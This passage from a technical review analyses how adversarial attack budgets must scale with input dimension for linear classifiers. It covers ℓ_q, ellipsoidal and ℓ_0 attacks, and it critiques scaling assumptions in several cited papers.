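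The theorem shows that the averages of |w_i|^{q*} and w_i² over the learned weights each converge to a fixed number, even though the weights are not independent draws, so the law of large numbers does not apply to them directly. When both limits are positive, the dual norm grows like d^{1/q*} and the standard deviation of the score grows like √d, as they do for random dense weights.

The same theorem gives the boundary error. In the notation used here, their formula is

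boundary error = ∫₀^t 2φ(ν) P(correct | ν) dν,

where t is again the shift in standard deviations of the score, φ is the standard Gaussian density, and P(correct | ν) is the probability that the unattacked prediction is right when the margin is ν standard deviations. If the classifier were always right, this integral would equal 2Φ(t) − 1, the flip fraction. If its weights are uncorrelated with those of the true rule, P(correct | ν) is one half at every margin. Any positive correlation puts it between one half and one, and therefore

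½ × flip fraction ≤ boundary error ≤ flip fraction.

The boundary error therefore stays strictly between 0 and 1 as long as the flip fraction does, and both have the same critical scaling.

Suppose the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights is 0.8, and the labels contain no noise. The classifier then mislabels 20% of inputs without an attack. At the critical radius, where the attacker can flip half of all predictions, the boundary error is 33% and the robust error is about 54%. The attacker can also flip the predictions for another 17% of inputs, which the classifier had already mislabelled.

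### How papers state the scaling

Taheri and colleagues give the clearest explanation for the factor of 1/√d in their ℓ_∞ budget. They first solve the attacker's problem inside the training objective, which leaves the loss as a function of

y⟨w,x⟩ − (ε̃/√d) ‖w‖_1.

They then compare the two terms for weights of Euclidean length about 1, the length of the true weights in their model. With uncorrelated features of variance 1, the first term is of order 1 for any d. The ℓ_1 norm of the weights is of order √d, so the second term is of order 1 only if it also contains a factor of 1/√d.

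This is the same comparison of margin and shift, with the weights scaled to length 1 instead of having entries of size 1. Taheri and colleagues call it a heuristic that their proof makes precise. The comparison relies on dense weights. Their assumptions guarantee this for the true weights, whose entries, multiplied by √d, must approach a fixed distribution as d grows. This rules out a vector with only a few non-zero entries.

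They also point out that the reduction works for any ℓ_q attack if the dual norm ‖w‖_{q*} replaces ‖w‖_1. Dense weights of length 1 have a dual norm of order d^{1/q* − 1/2}, so the budget needs a factor of d^{1/2 − 1/q*}. This factor equals 1 at q = 2, which agrees with their constant ℓ_2 budget.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro state the general rate as an assumption. For q > 1 and under the unit-length convention, they require

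ε = O(d^{−1/q*}),

and they remark that earlier analyses, including that of Taheri and colleagues, use the same scaling. The conversion between conventions bears this out. At q = ∞ the condition allows a radius of order 1/d, and multiplying by √d gives the 1/√d of Taheri and colleagues.

As written, though, the assumption is too weak, because O(d^{−1/q*}) means "at most a constant times d^{−1/q*}" and sets no lower limit. A radius of zero satisfies it, and so does an ℓ_2 radius of 1/d², for which the flip fraction goes to zero. To keep the flip fraction away from both zero and one as d grows, ε must be of exact order d^{−1/q*}, that is, between two positive constant multiples of that rate. The paper does this in practice by defining ε̃ = ε d^{1/q*} and holding ε̃ fixed in its limiting formulas.

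The wording of their accompanying remark can also mislead. It describes a "slower scaling" as too weak and a faster one as strong enough to flip any label, which is correct if "slower" means a radius of smaller order. A reader who thinks of the radius as shrinking with d might read it the opposite way, since a radius that shrinks more slowly than d^{−1/q*} is too strong.

A more serious problem affects the scaling assumption in the first version of *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues use features of variance 1 there and, in the notation used here, require

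ε √d / d^{1/q*} = O(1).

This condition allows a radius of order d^{1/q* − 1/2}, but the critical rate is d^{1/2 − 1/q*}, so the exponent has the wrong sign. At q = 2 both exponents are zero, so the two rates agree despite the error. At q = ∞, where q* = 1, the condition allows an attacker to change every feature by an amount of order √d, although a change of order 1/√d is enough to put half the predictions at risk. For 10,000 features, the two rates are 100 and 0.01.

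The condition is different in the journal version of 2026, but it still does not give the critical rate. It now has both powers of d in the denominator:

ε / (√d · d^{1/q*}) = O(1).

If this is read as a product, it allows an ℓ_∞ radius of order d^{3/2}, which is even further from 1/√d. At q = 2 it allows a radius of order d, which is also wrong and contradicts the same paper's treatment of attacks in a weighted Euclidean norm, where ε stays constant as d grows. A misprint seems the most likely explanation, because dividing by the quotient √d / d^{1/q*} instead of the product would give exactly the right condition.

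The paper's own derivation supports the corrected form. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues solve the attacker's problem and obtain a shift of (ε/√d)‖w‖_{q*}, where the 1/√d comes from their definition of the score. They note that all terms in the objective must scale the same way with d. Since ‖w‖_{q*} grows like d^{1/q*}, ε d^{1/q*}/√d must stay of order 1, which is the critical scaling for features of variance 1.

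The mistake does not affect the limiting error formulas, because the ε in them is already the rescaled radius. The simulations also fit this reading. One uses ℓ_∞ attacks with ε = 0.2 on 1,000 features, and the plotted robust errors are near 50%. If 0.2 were the actual change to each feature, an attacker could flip practically every prediction of a classifier with dense weights, and the robust error would be close to 100%. As a rescaled radius, 0.2 corresponds to a change of 0.006 standard deviations per feature, which flips about 13% of predictions when the weights are Gaussian.

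## Radii that are too small or too large

As d grows, the flip fraction converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if ε follows the critical rate, and to 0 or 1 if ε scales as any other power of d. To find how fast it converges to 0 or 1, we can multiply the critical rate by d^{−a} or d^{a}, with a > 0, so that the rescaled radius ε̃ is d^{−a} or d^{a}. For Gaussian inputs and weights, the score then shifts by t ≈ c d^{−a} or t ≈ c d^{a} standard deviations, and the flip fraction is 2Φ(t) − 1.

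### Below the critical rate

The flip fraction is the area under the standard Gaussian density φ between −t and t. Since φ is highest at zero and falls on both sides, this area lies between two rectangles:

2tφ(t) ≤ flip fraction ≤ 2tφ(0).

As t goes to zero the two bounds merge, and because φ(0) = 1/√(2π),

flip fraction ≈ √(2/π) t ≈ 0.8 c d^{−a}.

With an ℓ_2 attack and a = 1/4, the attacker flips 25% of predictions at d = 100, 8.0% at d = 10,000 and 2.5% at d = 1,000,000.

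The boundary error never exceeds the flip fraction, so it also goes to zero, and the robust error falls back to the ordinary error. In fact the boundary error is only about half the flip fraction here. In one of their proofs, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro derive the density of the signed margin, which is the score multiplied by the true label, in standard deviations. For labels without noise it is

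2φ(ν) Φ( ρν / √(1 − ρ²) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the learned score and the true one. At ν = 0 the second factor is one half for every ρ below 1, because a classifier is right only half the time on inputs at its own decision boundary. The boundary error is therefore about 0.4t, however accurate the classifier is elsewhere.

A classifier with ρ = 0.8 mislabels 20.5% of inputs without an attack. Against the same ℓ_2 attack, its robust error is 35% at d = 100, 25% at d = 10,000 and 22% at d = 1,000,000.

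The constant 0.8 depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary. If the inputs form two clouds with average scores two standard deviations from zero, the density at zero is lower by a factor of e², and the flip fraction is about 0.11t. The power of d would change only if the data had a gap around the boundary, because a shift smaller than the gap flips no inputs.

### Above the critical rate

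An input survives the attack if its margin exceeds t standard deviations. For z > t the ratio z/t is greater than 1, so

∫_t^∞ φ(z) dz ≤ ∫_t^∞ (z/t) φ(z) dz = φ(t)/t.

Counting both tails gives

surviving share ≤ √(2/π) e^{−t²/2} / t,

and for large t this bound is nearly exact. With t = c d^{a}, the exponent is −c² d^{2a}/2. For an ℓ_2 attack with a = 1/4, the surviving share is 0.16% at d = 100, about 10^{−23} at d = 10,000 and about 10^{−219} at d = 1,000,000.

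The same bound gives the rate of convergence to a limit mentioned earlier. Under the unit-length convention, a fixed ε is too large by a factor of d^{1/q*}, so the surviving share falls roughly like e^{−ε²d/2} for ℓ_2 attacks and e^{−ε²d²/π} for ℓ_∞ attacks.

The two speeds differ because the Gaussian density is almost flat near zero and falls very rapidly in its tail. Reducing a small shift by some factor reduces the flip fraction by the same factor, while enlarging a large shift flips nearly all the predictions that had not yet flipped. A radius ten times smaller than the critical radius still flips 5.4% of predictions, whereas a radius ten times larger leaves only about one in 65 billion unchanged.

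Below the critical rate, the result uses the Gaussian assumption only to ensure that the score has a finite, positive density at zero. Above it, the tail of the score determines how fast the surviving share falls to zero. If the features are independent with mean zero and never exceed B in absolute value, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the surviving share by 2e^{−t²/(2B²)}, which still decays exponentially in d^{2a}. If instead the overall scale of the inputs varies so much that the score has a power-law tail, with P(|score| > t) proportional to t^{−3}, the surviving share falls only like d^{−3a}.

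### Why the robust error tends to 1

When the radius is too large, a classifier under attack does worse than a coin toss, which has an error of one half. An input counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly and the attack cannot change that label, so the robust accuracy is at most the share of inputs whose labels the attack cannot change. In the formula of Tanner and colleagues, the shift is the upper limit of an integral over margins. As the shift goes to infinity, the integral covers every correctly classified input, and the boundary error tends to one minus the ordinary error.

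Reversing all the predictions would not help, because the attacker knows the classifier when choosing the perturbation and would push the inputs the other way.

The argument that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give for their budget, that an attacker who can move inputs by 2μ reduces the learner to guessing, seems to point to one half instead. (Moving each input by μ is already enough, since it puts both clouds at the origin.) Their argument concerns the best classifier anyone could choose. If the two labels are equally common, a rule that ignores the input and always answers +1 has a robust error of exactly 50% at any ε. A linear classifier that uses its input has no such protection. Its robust accuracy in their model is

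Φ( (⟨w,μ⟩ − ε‖w‖_{q*}) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

which goes to zero as ε grows. For example, let the features within each cloud be independent with variance 1, let μ have Euclidean length 2, and set w = μ. The classifier is right on 97.7% of inputs without an attack. An ℓ_2 budget of 2 brings that down to 50%, and a budget of 4, the length of 2μ, to 2.3%.

### Fixed budgets as features are added

A budget that stays fixed as d grows can be too small, too large or correctly scaled, depending on the norm. The table gives the flip fraction for three fixed budgets, with independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and Gaussian weights.

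| Fixed budget | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞, ε = 0.01 | 6.4% | 57.5% | all but about 10^{−15} |
| ℓ_2, ε = 0.1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| ℓ_1, ε = 1 | 21% | 3.2% | 0.40% |

In the ℓ_∞ row, the shift is 0.01 × 0.798√d standard deviations, which is 0.08, 0.8 and 8 at d = 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. An attack with this budget flips 10% of predictions at about 250 features, half at about 7,100 and 90% at about 42,500.

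For the ℓ_1 attack, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. Its median is 2.70 among 100 Gaussian weights, 3.98 among 10,000 and 4.96 among a million. Dividing by the Euclidean length of the weights, which is about √d, gives shifts of 0.27, 0.040 and 0.0050 standard deviations. The usual large-d approximation for the largest weight, √(2 ln d), overstates these shifts by 12%, 8% and 6%. At d = 100, the shift also varies noticeably between draws of the weights, because it depends on a single weight.

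The classifiers and the data are the same in all three rows. The opposite trends in the first and last rows come from holding ε fixed while the critical radius changes with d.

A budget can also grow faster with d than the critical radius does. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a paper on attacks against quantum classifiers, uses an ℓ_2 budget of κ√d in its scaling experiments. The paper justifies this choice by noting that a perturbation capped at κ per pixel can have this norm, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ typically does. Against a linear classifier with features of variance 1, this budget is too large by a factor of √d. With κ = 0.01, an attack with this budget flips 8% of predictions at d = 100, 68% at d = 10,000 and practically all of them at d = 1,000,000. The budget may describe a realistic attacker, but the growing success rate would follow from the budget alone.

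### In what sense the threshold is sharp

Suppose an ℓ_∞ attacker has a budget of d^{−b} under the unit-variance convention. As d goes to infinity, the flip fraction tends to 1 if b < 1/2 and to 0 if b > 1/2. At b = 1/2 it is 57.5%.

At the critical rate, the limiting flip fraction 2Φ(cε̃) − 1 rises smoothly with ε̃, so no particular value of ε̃ separates safe classifiers from vulnerable ones.

Random graph theory has terms for this. It studies graphs on n points in which each pair is joined with probability p, and the value of p at which a property appears. *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms* (2013) calls a threshold sharp if the width of the interval over which the property appears, divided by the critical p, tends to zero. Otherwise the threshold is coarse. *Combinatorial theorems in sparse random sets* (2010) gives connectedness as an example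 of a property with a sharp threshold, and the appearance of a triangle as one without.

By this definition, the critical radius is a coarse threshold. The gap between the radius that flips 10% of predictions and the radius that flips 90% is 2.25 times the critical radius, and this ratio does not change with d.

By contrast, the threshold in n/d that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found for separating a training set under attack is sharp. Whether a classifier can get every training example right depends on all n examples together, and the random differences between them average out as n grows. The flip fraction concerns one random input at a time. Adding features makes the dual norm of the weights more predictable, but the margin of a single input, in standard deviations, varies just as much.

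Even the jump in the exponent takes shape slowly. The radii that flip 10% and 90% of predictions differ by a factor of 13.1, and a change of Δ in the exponent changes the radius by a factor of d^Δ. The transition therefore spans a range of exponents of width

ln 13.1 / ln d,

which is 0.56 at d = 100, 0.28 at d = 10,000 and still 0.19 at d = 1,000,000. If a researcher made an ℓ_2 budget too small by a factor of d^{−0.05}, the attack would flip 57% of predictions at d = 100 and 38% at d = 1,000,000, compared with 68% at the critical rate with ε̃ = 1. A simulation could easily miss such a mistake, because the flip fraction would be nowhere near zero.

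### A check at 500 features

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro compared their limiting formulas with simulations at d = 500. They trained classifiers on 500 examples without attack, using a weak penalty on the size of the weights, and plotted the errors under attack against the rescaled radius ε̃. The points from ten simulations agree well with the theoretical curves for both the usual robust error and the errors under label-preserving attacks.

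This test is more demanding than checking the flip-fraction formula for given weights, because the theory must also predict the trained weights' size, dual norm and alignment with the true rule. For given weights, the formula is exact at every d when the inputs are Gaussian.

The test gives weaker evidence about the rate. At a single dimension, ε̃ is ε multiplied by a fixed number, so a wrong power of d could be offset by a wrong constant. But the constant comes from the theory and isn't fitted to the simulations. If it is right, an error of 0.1 in the exponent would shift the points horizontally by a factor of 500^{0.1}, or about 1.9, which would be hard to overlook. A direct test of the rate would hold ε̃ fixed, vary d and check whether the errors stay the same.

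Another of their plots does vary d, for label-preserving ℓ_2 attacks on weights whose correlation with the true rule is 0.5. It shows the success probability against the unscaled ε, so each dimension has its own curve. According to their formula, the curves would coincide if the horizontal axis were ε√d. The simulated points follow the curves, but they come from drawing Gaussian inputs and counting how many satisfy the condition for a successful attack, so they confirm the Gaussian calculation and provide no evidence about trained weights.

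The researchers also simulated a model with 1,024 hidden variables, in which the classifier receives only random linear combinations of these variables. Under label-preserving attacks, which must leave the true score unchanged, the robust error again approached the ordinary error as the attack weakened and 1 as it strengthened.

### What a theorem at the wrong scaling would show

A larger budget never lowers the robust error of a given classifier, so a theorem that gives the limiting error at the critical rate for every fixed ε̃ also determines the limits at other rates. Suppose ε̃ = d^{−a} with a > 0, and fix any η > 0. Once d is large enough, d^{−a} is below η, so the robust error is at most its value at ε̃ = η, whose limit is close to the ordinary error when η is small. The same argument with a large η shows that the robust error tends to 1 when ε̃ = d^{a}. The theorem does not give the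 speeds of convergence, which require the Gaussian calculation above.

Below the critical rate, a theorem that a training method's boundary error vanishes as d grows can be true without showing that the method produces robustness, because random weights chosen without any data would satisfy it too. For example, with features of variance 1, every classifier with dense weights becomes immune to an ℓ_1 attack with a budget of 1 as d grows.

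Above the critical rate, one could prove that the robust error tends to 1 whatever the training method. This would be a real limitation if attackers had such a large budget. It would not show that linear classifiers can't be defended against weaker attacks, or that all training methods are equally good.

A theorem that also gave the speed of convergence would be more informative. Below the critical rate, the flip fraction multiplied by d^{a} tends to 0.8c. Above it, the logarithm of the surviving share, divided by d^{2a}, tends to −c²/2. Classifiers with a smaller c, that is, a smaller dual norm relative to the standard deviation of their scores, do better in both cases, but neither expression contains the correlation ρ with the true rule. How much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller dual norm can be determined only at the critical scaling, because that is the only case where ρ and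 the shift both affect the limiting robust error.

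## What changes the rate: sparse weights, correlated features and extreme norms

The critical rate d^{1/q − 1/2} holds for dense weights and uncorrelated features of variance 1. It follows from a formula that does not contain d:

critical radius = 0.674 ‖w‖_2 / ‖w‖_{q*}.

Adding features changes the critical radius only if it changes the ratio of the two norms. For dense weights, the ratio scales as a power of d, but for other weights it can change more slowly or not at all.

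### Sparse weights

Suppose that k of the d weights are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Then ‖w‖_2 = √k and ‖w‖_{q*} = k^{1/q*}, so

critical radius = 0.674 k^{1/q − 1/2}.

When the weights are sparse, the rate depends on the number of non-zero weights instead of the total number of features. A classifier that uses ten features has the same critical radius whether the input has ten features or a million, because the attacker gains nothing by changing a feature that the classifier ignores.

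The table compares two classifiers on inputs with 10,000 features of variance 1.

| Attack norm | Critical radius, 10 equal weights | Critical radius, 10,000 equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_1 | 2.13 | 67.4 |
| ℓ_{4/3} | 1.20 | 6.74 |
| ℓ_2 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| ℓ_4 | 0.379 | 0.0674 |
| ℓ_∞ | 0.213 | 0.00674 |

Against ℓ_∞ attacks, the sparse classifier tolerates a radius about 32 times as large as the dense one does. A budget of 0.00674 flips half of the dense classifier's predictions and 1.7% of the sparse one's. The attacker can change every feature by ε, so each additional non-zero weight adds another ε of shift, while the typical margin grows only like √k, where k is the number of non-zero weights.

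Against ℓ_1 attacks, the advantage reverses. The attacker can do no better than put the whole budget into one feature, which has a large influence on a sum of ten terms but very little on a sum of 10,000. Spreading the weights over more features therefore makes a classifier more vulnerable when q is above 2 and less vulnerable when q is below 2, and it makes no difference when q is 2.

Sparsity changes the exponent of d only if k, the number of non-zero weights, grows more slowly than d. If a tenth of the weights are non-zero at every d, the critical ℓ_∞ radius is √10 times as large as for d equal weights, but it still falls like 1/√d. If k = √d, the radius falls like d^{−1/4}.

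When the weights are unequal, (‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2)² acts as an effective number of weights against ℓ_∞ attacks, since the critical radius is 0.674 divided by its square root. For Gaussian weights this number is about 0.64d. Suppose instead that the i-th largest weight is proportional to i^{−s}. If s is below 1/2, the effective number is proportional to d, so the critical radius falls at the usual rate, d^{−1/2}. If s is between 1/2 and 1, the radius falls more slowly, like d^{−(1−s)}. If s is above 1, it levels off at a positive value, even though no weight is zero.

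Under the unit-length convention, an unrestricted attacker with a fixed radius and q > 1 flips almost every prediction as d grows, even if the weights are sparse, though sparsity can change how quickly this happens. The ratio ‖w‖_{q*}/‖w‖_2 is at least 1 for q ≥ 2 and at least d^{1/q* − 1/2} for q between 1 and 2, so the attack can shift the score by at least ε√d or ε d^{1/q*} standard deviations, respectively, whatever the weights. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro note that sparse classifiers may be an exception to their finding that a fixed radius eventually flips almost every prediction, but their remark concerns label-preserving attacks, which also depend on how much the classifier and the true rule rely on the same features.

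In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compressed images with either principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the pixels with a few weighted sums that capture as much variance as possible, or sparse PCA, in which most of the weights are zero. A small neural network then classified the compressed images. On handwritten digits and a two-class set of colour photographs, accuracy fell more slowly under strong attacks with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA.

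Steunou and colleagues argue that, for a linear classifier on the compressed image, sparsity reduces the dual norm of the combined pixel weights and so enlarges the local robust radius. The argument is plausible for ℓ_∞ attacks but weaker for ℓ_2, where their bound depends on the largest factor by which the compression can stretch a vector. By their definitions, this factor is exactly 1 for PCA and at least 1 for sparse PCA, so sparsity cannot reduce it. A smaller dual norm does not enlarge the radius if the margins shrink in proportion.

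### Correlated features

When features have unequal variances or are correlated, √(wᵀΣw) replaces ‖w‖_2 in the formula for the critical radius. The covariance matrix Σ affects the margins but not the shift, because the attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget, even one that would be unusual in real data.

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The score of a classifier that adds them has variance 3.98, while the score of one that subtracts them has variance 0.02. Both classifiers have weights of absolute value 1, so an ℓ_∞ attack with a given budget can shift both scores by the same amount. The critical ℓ_∞ radius is 0.67 for the sum and 0.048 for the difference. The radius for the difference is smaller because the two features rarely differ by much in the data, but an attacker can easily push them apart.

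In general, w is a combination of the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction, and wᵀΣw/‖w‖_2² is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the share of ‖w‖_2² in each direction. For an ℓ_2 attack, the critical radius is 0.674 times the square root of this average. The typical margin is therefore larger when a larger share of the squared weight lies in high-variance directions.

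If all eigenvalues of the feature covariance stay between two positive constants as d grows, correlations change the constant in the critical radius but not the rate. The rate changes only if the average eigenvalue, weighted by the squared component of the weight vector along each eigenvector, grows or shrinks with d. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1. One eigenvalue is then about 0.1d, and its eigenvector has equal entries. A classifier with d equal weights lies along this eigenvector, so its critical ℓ_∞ radius levels off as features are added and is 0.213 at d = 10,000. If half of the weights are 1 and half are −1, the part that all features share cancels out of the score. The radius is then 0.0064 at the same d and falls like 1/√d. Independent Gaussian weights also keep the usual rate, because positive and negative weights largely cancel.

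### An experiment with power-law covariance

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro study a covariance matrix whose i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^{−β}, scaled so that the eigenvalues sum to d. At β = 0 all directions have variance 1, and as β grows the variance concentrates in the first few. The true rule uses only the first direction. They compare two classifiers whose weights each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true weights. One spreads its remaining weight equally over directions 2 to 11, and the other over all directions from 12 onward.

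The attack is label-preserving, so the attacker may not move inputs along the first direction. Its ℓ_2 radius is fixed at 1. For d = 16, 128 and 1,024, the researchers plot the attack's success probability against β, along with the frequency of success among 10,000 simulated inputs. Their formula gives the following values for these settings.

| Remaining weight | d | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
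| Directions 2 to 11 | 16 | 61% | 47% | 39% |
| Directions 12 onward | 16 | 61% | 53% | 41% |
| Directions 2 to 11 | 1,024 | 61% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Directions 12 onward | 1,024 | 61% | 11.7% | 5.5% |

Both classifiers become safer as β increases, because a quarter of their squared weight lies on the first direction. With 1,024 features, the variance of that direction is 1 at β = 0, 136 at β = 1 and 623 at β = 2. This direction supplies most of the margin for both classifiers, so the gap between them is small. If neither classifier put any weight on it, the success probabilities at β = 1 with 1,024 features would be 15% and 80%.

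At d = 1,024, the formula gives a difference in log-odds between the two classifiers of zero at β = 0, 0.26 at β = 1 and 0.08 at β = 2. These values do not support the paper's description of the second classifier as more vulnerable by a constant factor on the logit (log-odds) scale.

In the experiment, the critical ℓ_2 radius also stops being constant. It grows with the square root of the largest eigenvalue, as d^{β/2} for β between 0 and 1 and as √d for β above 1. A fixed radius of 1 is therefore below the critical rate for every β above 0, and the success probability goes to zero as features are added.

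### Ellipsoidal attack norms

An ℓ_q norm treats all features alike, although some may be easier to tamper with than others. Tanner and colleagues describe such differences with an attack matrix Σ_v, which is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The attacker may use any perturbation with

√(δᵀ Σ_v^{−1} δ) ≤ ε.

These perturbations fill an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where Σ_v has large eigenvalues. If Σ_v is the identity matrix, the ellipsoid is a ball and the attack is an ordinary ℓ_2 attack.

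To find the shift, write δ = Σ_v^{1/2}u. The constraint becomes ‖u‖_2 ≤ ε, and the change in ⟨w,x⟩ becomes ⟨Σ_v^{1/2}w, u⟩, which is largest when u is parallel to Σ_v^{1/2}w. The maximum is ε√(wᵀΣ_v w). With the factor of 1/√d that Tanner and colleagues put in the score, the shift is

ε √(wᵀΣ_v w) / √d.

That factor cancels as before, leaving

critical radius = 0.674 √(wᵀΣw) / √(wᵀΣ_v w).

If both quadratic forms grow in proportion to d, as they do in the limit that Tanner and colleagues study, the critical radius is constant in d. If the attack matrix equals the covariance matrix, the perturbations have the same shape as the data and no direction is safer than any other, so the critical radius is 0.674 for every linear classifier.

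Their block feature model makes this easy to calculate. It divides the features into blocks, and the features within a block share the same variance ψ and entry Υ of the attack matrix, which measures how far the attacker can move them. A classifier that uses only one block has a critical radius of 0.674√(ψ/Υ). If it uses several blocks, its critical radius lies between the smallest and largest of those blocks' individual values.

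For example, suppose the features form two blocks of equal size, with variances 1 and 0.01, and the attack is ℓ_2. The critical radius is 0.674 for a classifier that uses only the first block, 0.067 for one that uses only the second, and 0.479 for one with equal weights on all features. With equal weights, the second block accounts for only 1% of the variance of the score but half of the squared shift. Setting its weights to zero would raise the radius by 41%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the block contributes to accuracy.

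Tanner and colleagues distinguish the usefulness of features from their robustness. They define usefulness as the average of the true rule's score multiplied by the label, and robustness as the same average under the worst attack, which equals usefulness minus the shift. With Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, usefulness is 0.8 standard deviations of the score, so robustness is positive as long as the shift is below that value. At a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, an attacker can flip 57.5% of the true rule's predictions.

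They also consider blocks of one feature each, with variances that follow a power law. When they hold usefulness fixed and make the power law steeper, fewer features are robust. In the power-law experiment above, by contrast, a steeper spectrum made both classifiers safer, because the total variance was fixed and both classifiers relied on the direction whose variance increased. A steeper power law raises the variance of the first few directions relative to the rest, so its effect on a classifier depends on which directions the classifier uses.

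### The logarithm at q = 1

For an ℓ_1 attack, q* is infinite and the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. Among d standard Gaussian weights, the expected number with an absolute value above u is approximately

d √(2/π) e^{−u²/2} / u.

This equals 1 when u²/2 is close to ln d, so the largest weight is about √(2 ln d). The critical radius under the unit-variance convention is then

critical radius ≈ 0.674 √d / √(2 ln d) ≈ 0.48 √(d / ln d).

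Using the median of the largest weight instead of the approximation gives a critical radius of 2.5 at d = 100, 17 at d = 10,000 and 136 at d = 1,000,000.

Under the unit-length convention, the critical ℓ_1 radius falls like 1/√(ln d). The general rate d^{1/q − 1/2} misses this logarithm because it gives √d at q = 1, which would make the critical radius constant. Because the true radius shrinks, the fraction of predictions flipped by a fixed ℓ_1 radius tends to 1 as d goes to infinity, but extremely slowly. A radius of 0.1 flips 21% of predictions at d = 100 and 38% at d = 1,000,000, and it would take about 10^{60} features to reach 90%.

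The asymptotic theorems of Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro and of Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues exclude this case by assuming q > 1. Their formulas require the average of |w_i|^{q*} over all weights to approach a fixed number. When q* is infinite, that average does not exist, and the largest weight does not settle at a fixed value as d grows.

The distribution of the weights also changes the rate at q = 1, whereas for larger q it changes only the constant. When all d weights are equal, the rate has no logarithmic factor, and the critical radius at d = 10,000 is 67. With Gaussian weights the radius is 17. With Laplace weights, whose largest values grow like ln d, it is about 10 and grows like √d/ln d.

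When q is just above 1, the theorems' assumption holds, but the formulas may be inaccurate unless d is very large. For Gaussian weights, the average of |w_i|^{q*} comes mostly from weights of about √q* standard deviations. At q = 1.05 (q* = 21), this is 4.6 standard deviations, and only about one weight in 200,000 is that large. With 10,000 features there will usually be none, so the limiting formula will overestimate the dual norm.

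An ℓ_1 attack at the critical radius also has a much larger Euclidean norm than attacks with q of 4/3 or more. With 10,000 Gaussian weights, the ℓ_1 attacker has to move a single feature by 17 standard deviations, about four times the magnitude of the largest feature in a typical input.

### Changing a few features by any amount

In an ℓ_0 attack with budget m, the attacker may replace up to m features with any values. The number of changed features is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the number, and it has no useful dual. If any weight is non-zero, the attacker can produce any score by changing the corresponding feature alone. A budget of m = 1 therefore flips every prediction at every d, so a plain linear classifier has no critical budget.

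*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) gives the robust error of a linear classifier in this situation as 1/2. By the paper's definition, this error is 1 for any linear classifier with a non-zero weight, and 1/2 for a rule that always gives the same answer.

The failure depends on features being able to take any value. Suppose that each of 10,000 features is 1 or −1 with equal probability, that all weights are 1, and that the attacker can only switch features between these two values. Each change moves the score by 2, and the median margin is about 67, so the critical budget for flipping half of the predictions is about 34 features, or 0.34√d.

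When the features have no natural bounds, the classifier itself can limit the influence of extreme values. Delgosha and colleagues do this with a truncated score. The classifier sorts the products w_i x_i, discards the m largest and the m smallest, and adds the rest. For example, with four weights of 1 and the input (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.3), the plain score is 1.4. An attacker who changes 0.9 to −100 reduces it to −99.5. A truncated score with m = 1 discards −100 and 0.4 and comes to 0.1, so the prediction is still +1. No other change to a single feature brings the truncated score below 0.1.

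Delgosha and colleagues prove a general bound on the damage. Let M be the largest absolute value of any product w_i x_i before the attack. The attack leaves at least d − m products unaltered, so any altered product above M is among the m largest, which the classifier discards. It likewise discards any altered product below −M, so every product that survives truncation is between −M and M. By counting the terms that can enter, leave or change, they show that the truncated score after the attack differs from the plain score before it by at most 8mM.

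They apply this to two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with independent features of variance 1 and all entries of μ equal to 1/√d. Without an attack, the best classifier has an error of 15.9%. Its weights are also 1/√d, so M is about √(2 ln d)/√d, and the possible damage vanishes as d grows if m is much smaller than √(d/ln d). In that limit, a truncated classifier does as well as if there were no attacker.

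This guarantee is weak at realistic dimensions. For m = 1 and d = 10,000, the upper bound on the error is 61%, which is worse than guessing, and at d = 1,000,000 it is 37%. The result establishes how the tolerable budget grows with d, but the truncated classifier's true error may be much lower than the bound.

Larger budgets defeat every classifier, linear or not. Delgosha and colleagues prove this with an attack that makes the input independent of the label. The attacker leaves a feature alone if it points toward the wrong label. If it points toward the correct one, the attacker sometimes replaces it with a random number, with a probability chosen so that the feature ends up with the same distribution under both labels. Because any single feature has almost the same distribution under both labels to begin with, the attacker replaces each one with a probability of only about 0.8/√d. This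 comes to about 0.8√d changes on average, or 80 out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of at most 9. Their theorem allows a larger budget of √d ln d, at which no classifier can do better than guessing in the limit.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022) extended the result to other kinds of noise in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*. Each feature is the label times c/√d plus independent noise from a known distribution that meets certain smoothness conditions. Their classifier computes each feature's log-likelihood ratio between the two labels, discards the m largest and m smallest ratios, and adds up the rest. If m grows more slowly than d^{1/2 − η} for some η > 0, this classifier reaches the lowest error possible without an attack. If m grows faster than d^{1/2 + η}, the error of every classifier tends to at least 1/2. The threshold exponent is therefore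 1/2, but the theorem does not cover the case where m is a fixed multiple of √d.

The exponent also depends on how the signal is spread over the features. For features of variance 1, the budget that removes all information about the label is ‖μ‖_1 up to logarithmic factors, so if only k features carry the signal equally, k again replaces d. The 2021 paper also gives an example in which the error rises gradually. It divides the features into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same share of ‖μ‖_2² in each block. An attacker can erase the small blocks cheaply and needs a larger budget for each further one. With a budget of d^α, the lowest possible error tends to

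1 − Φ(√(1 − 2α))

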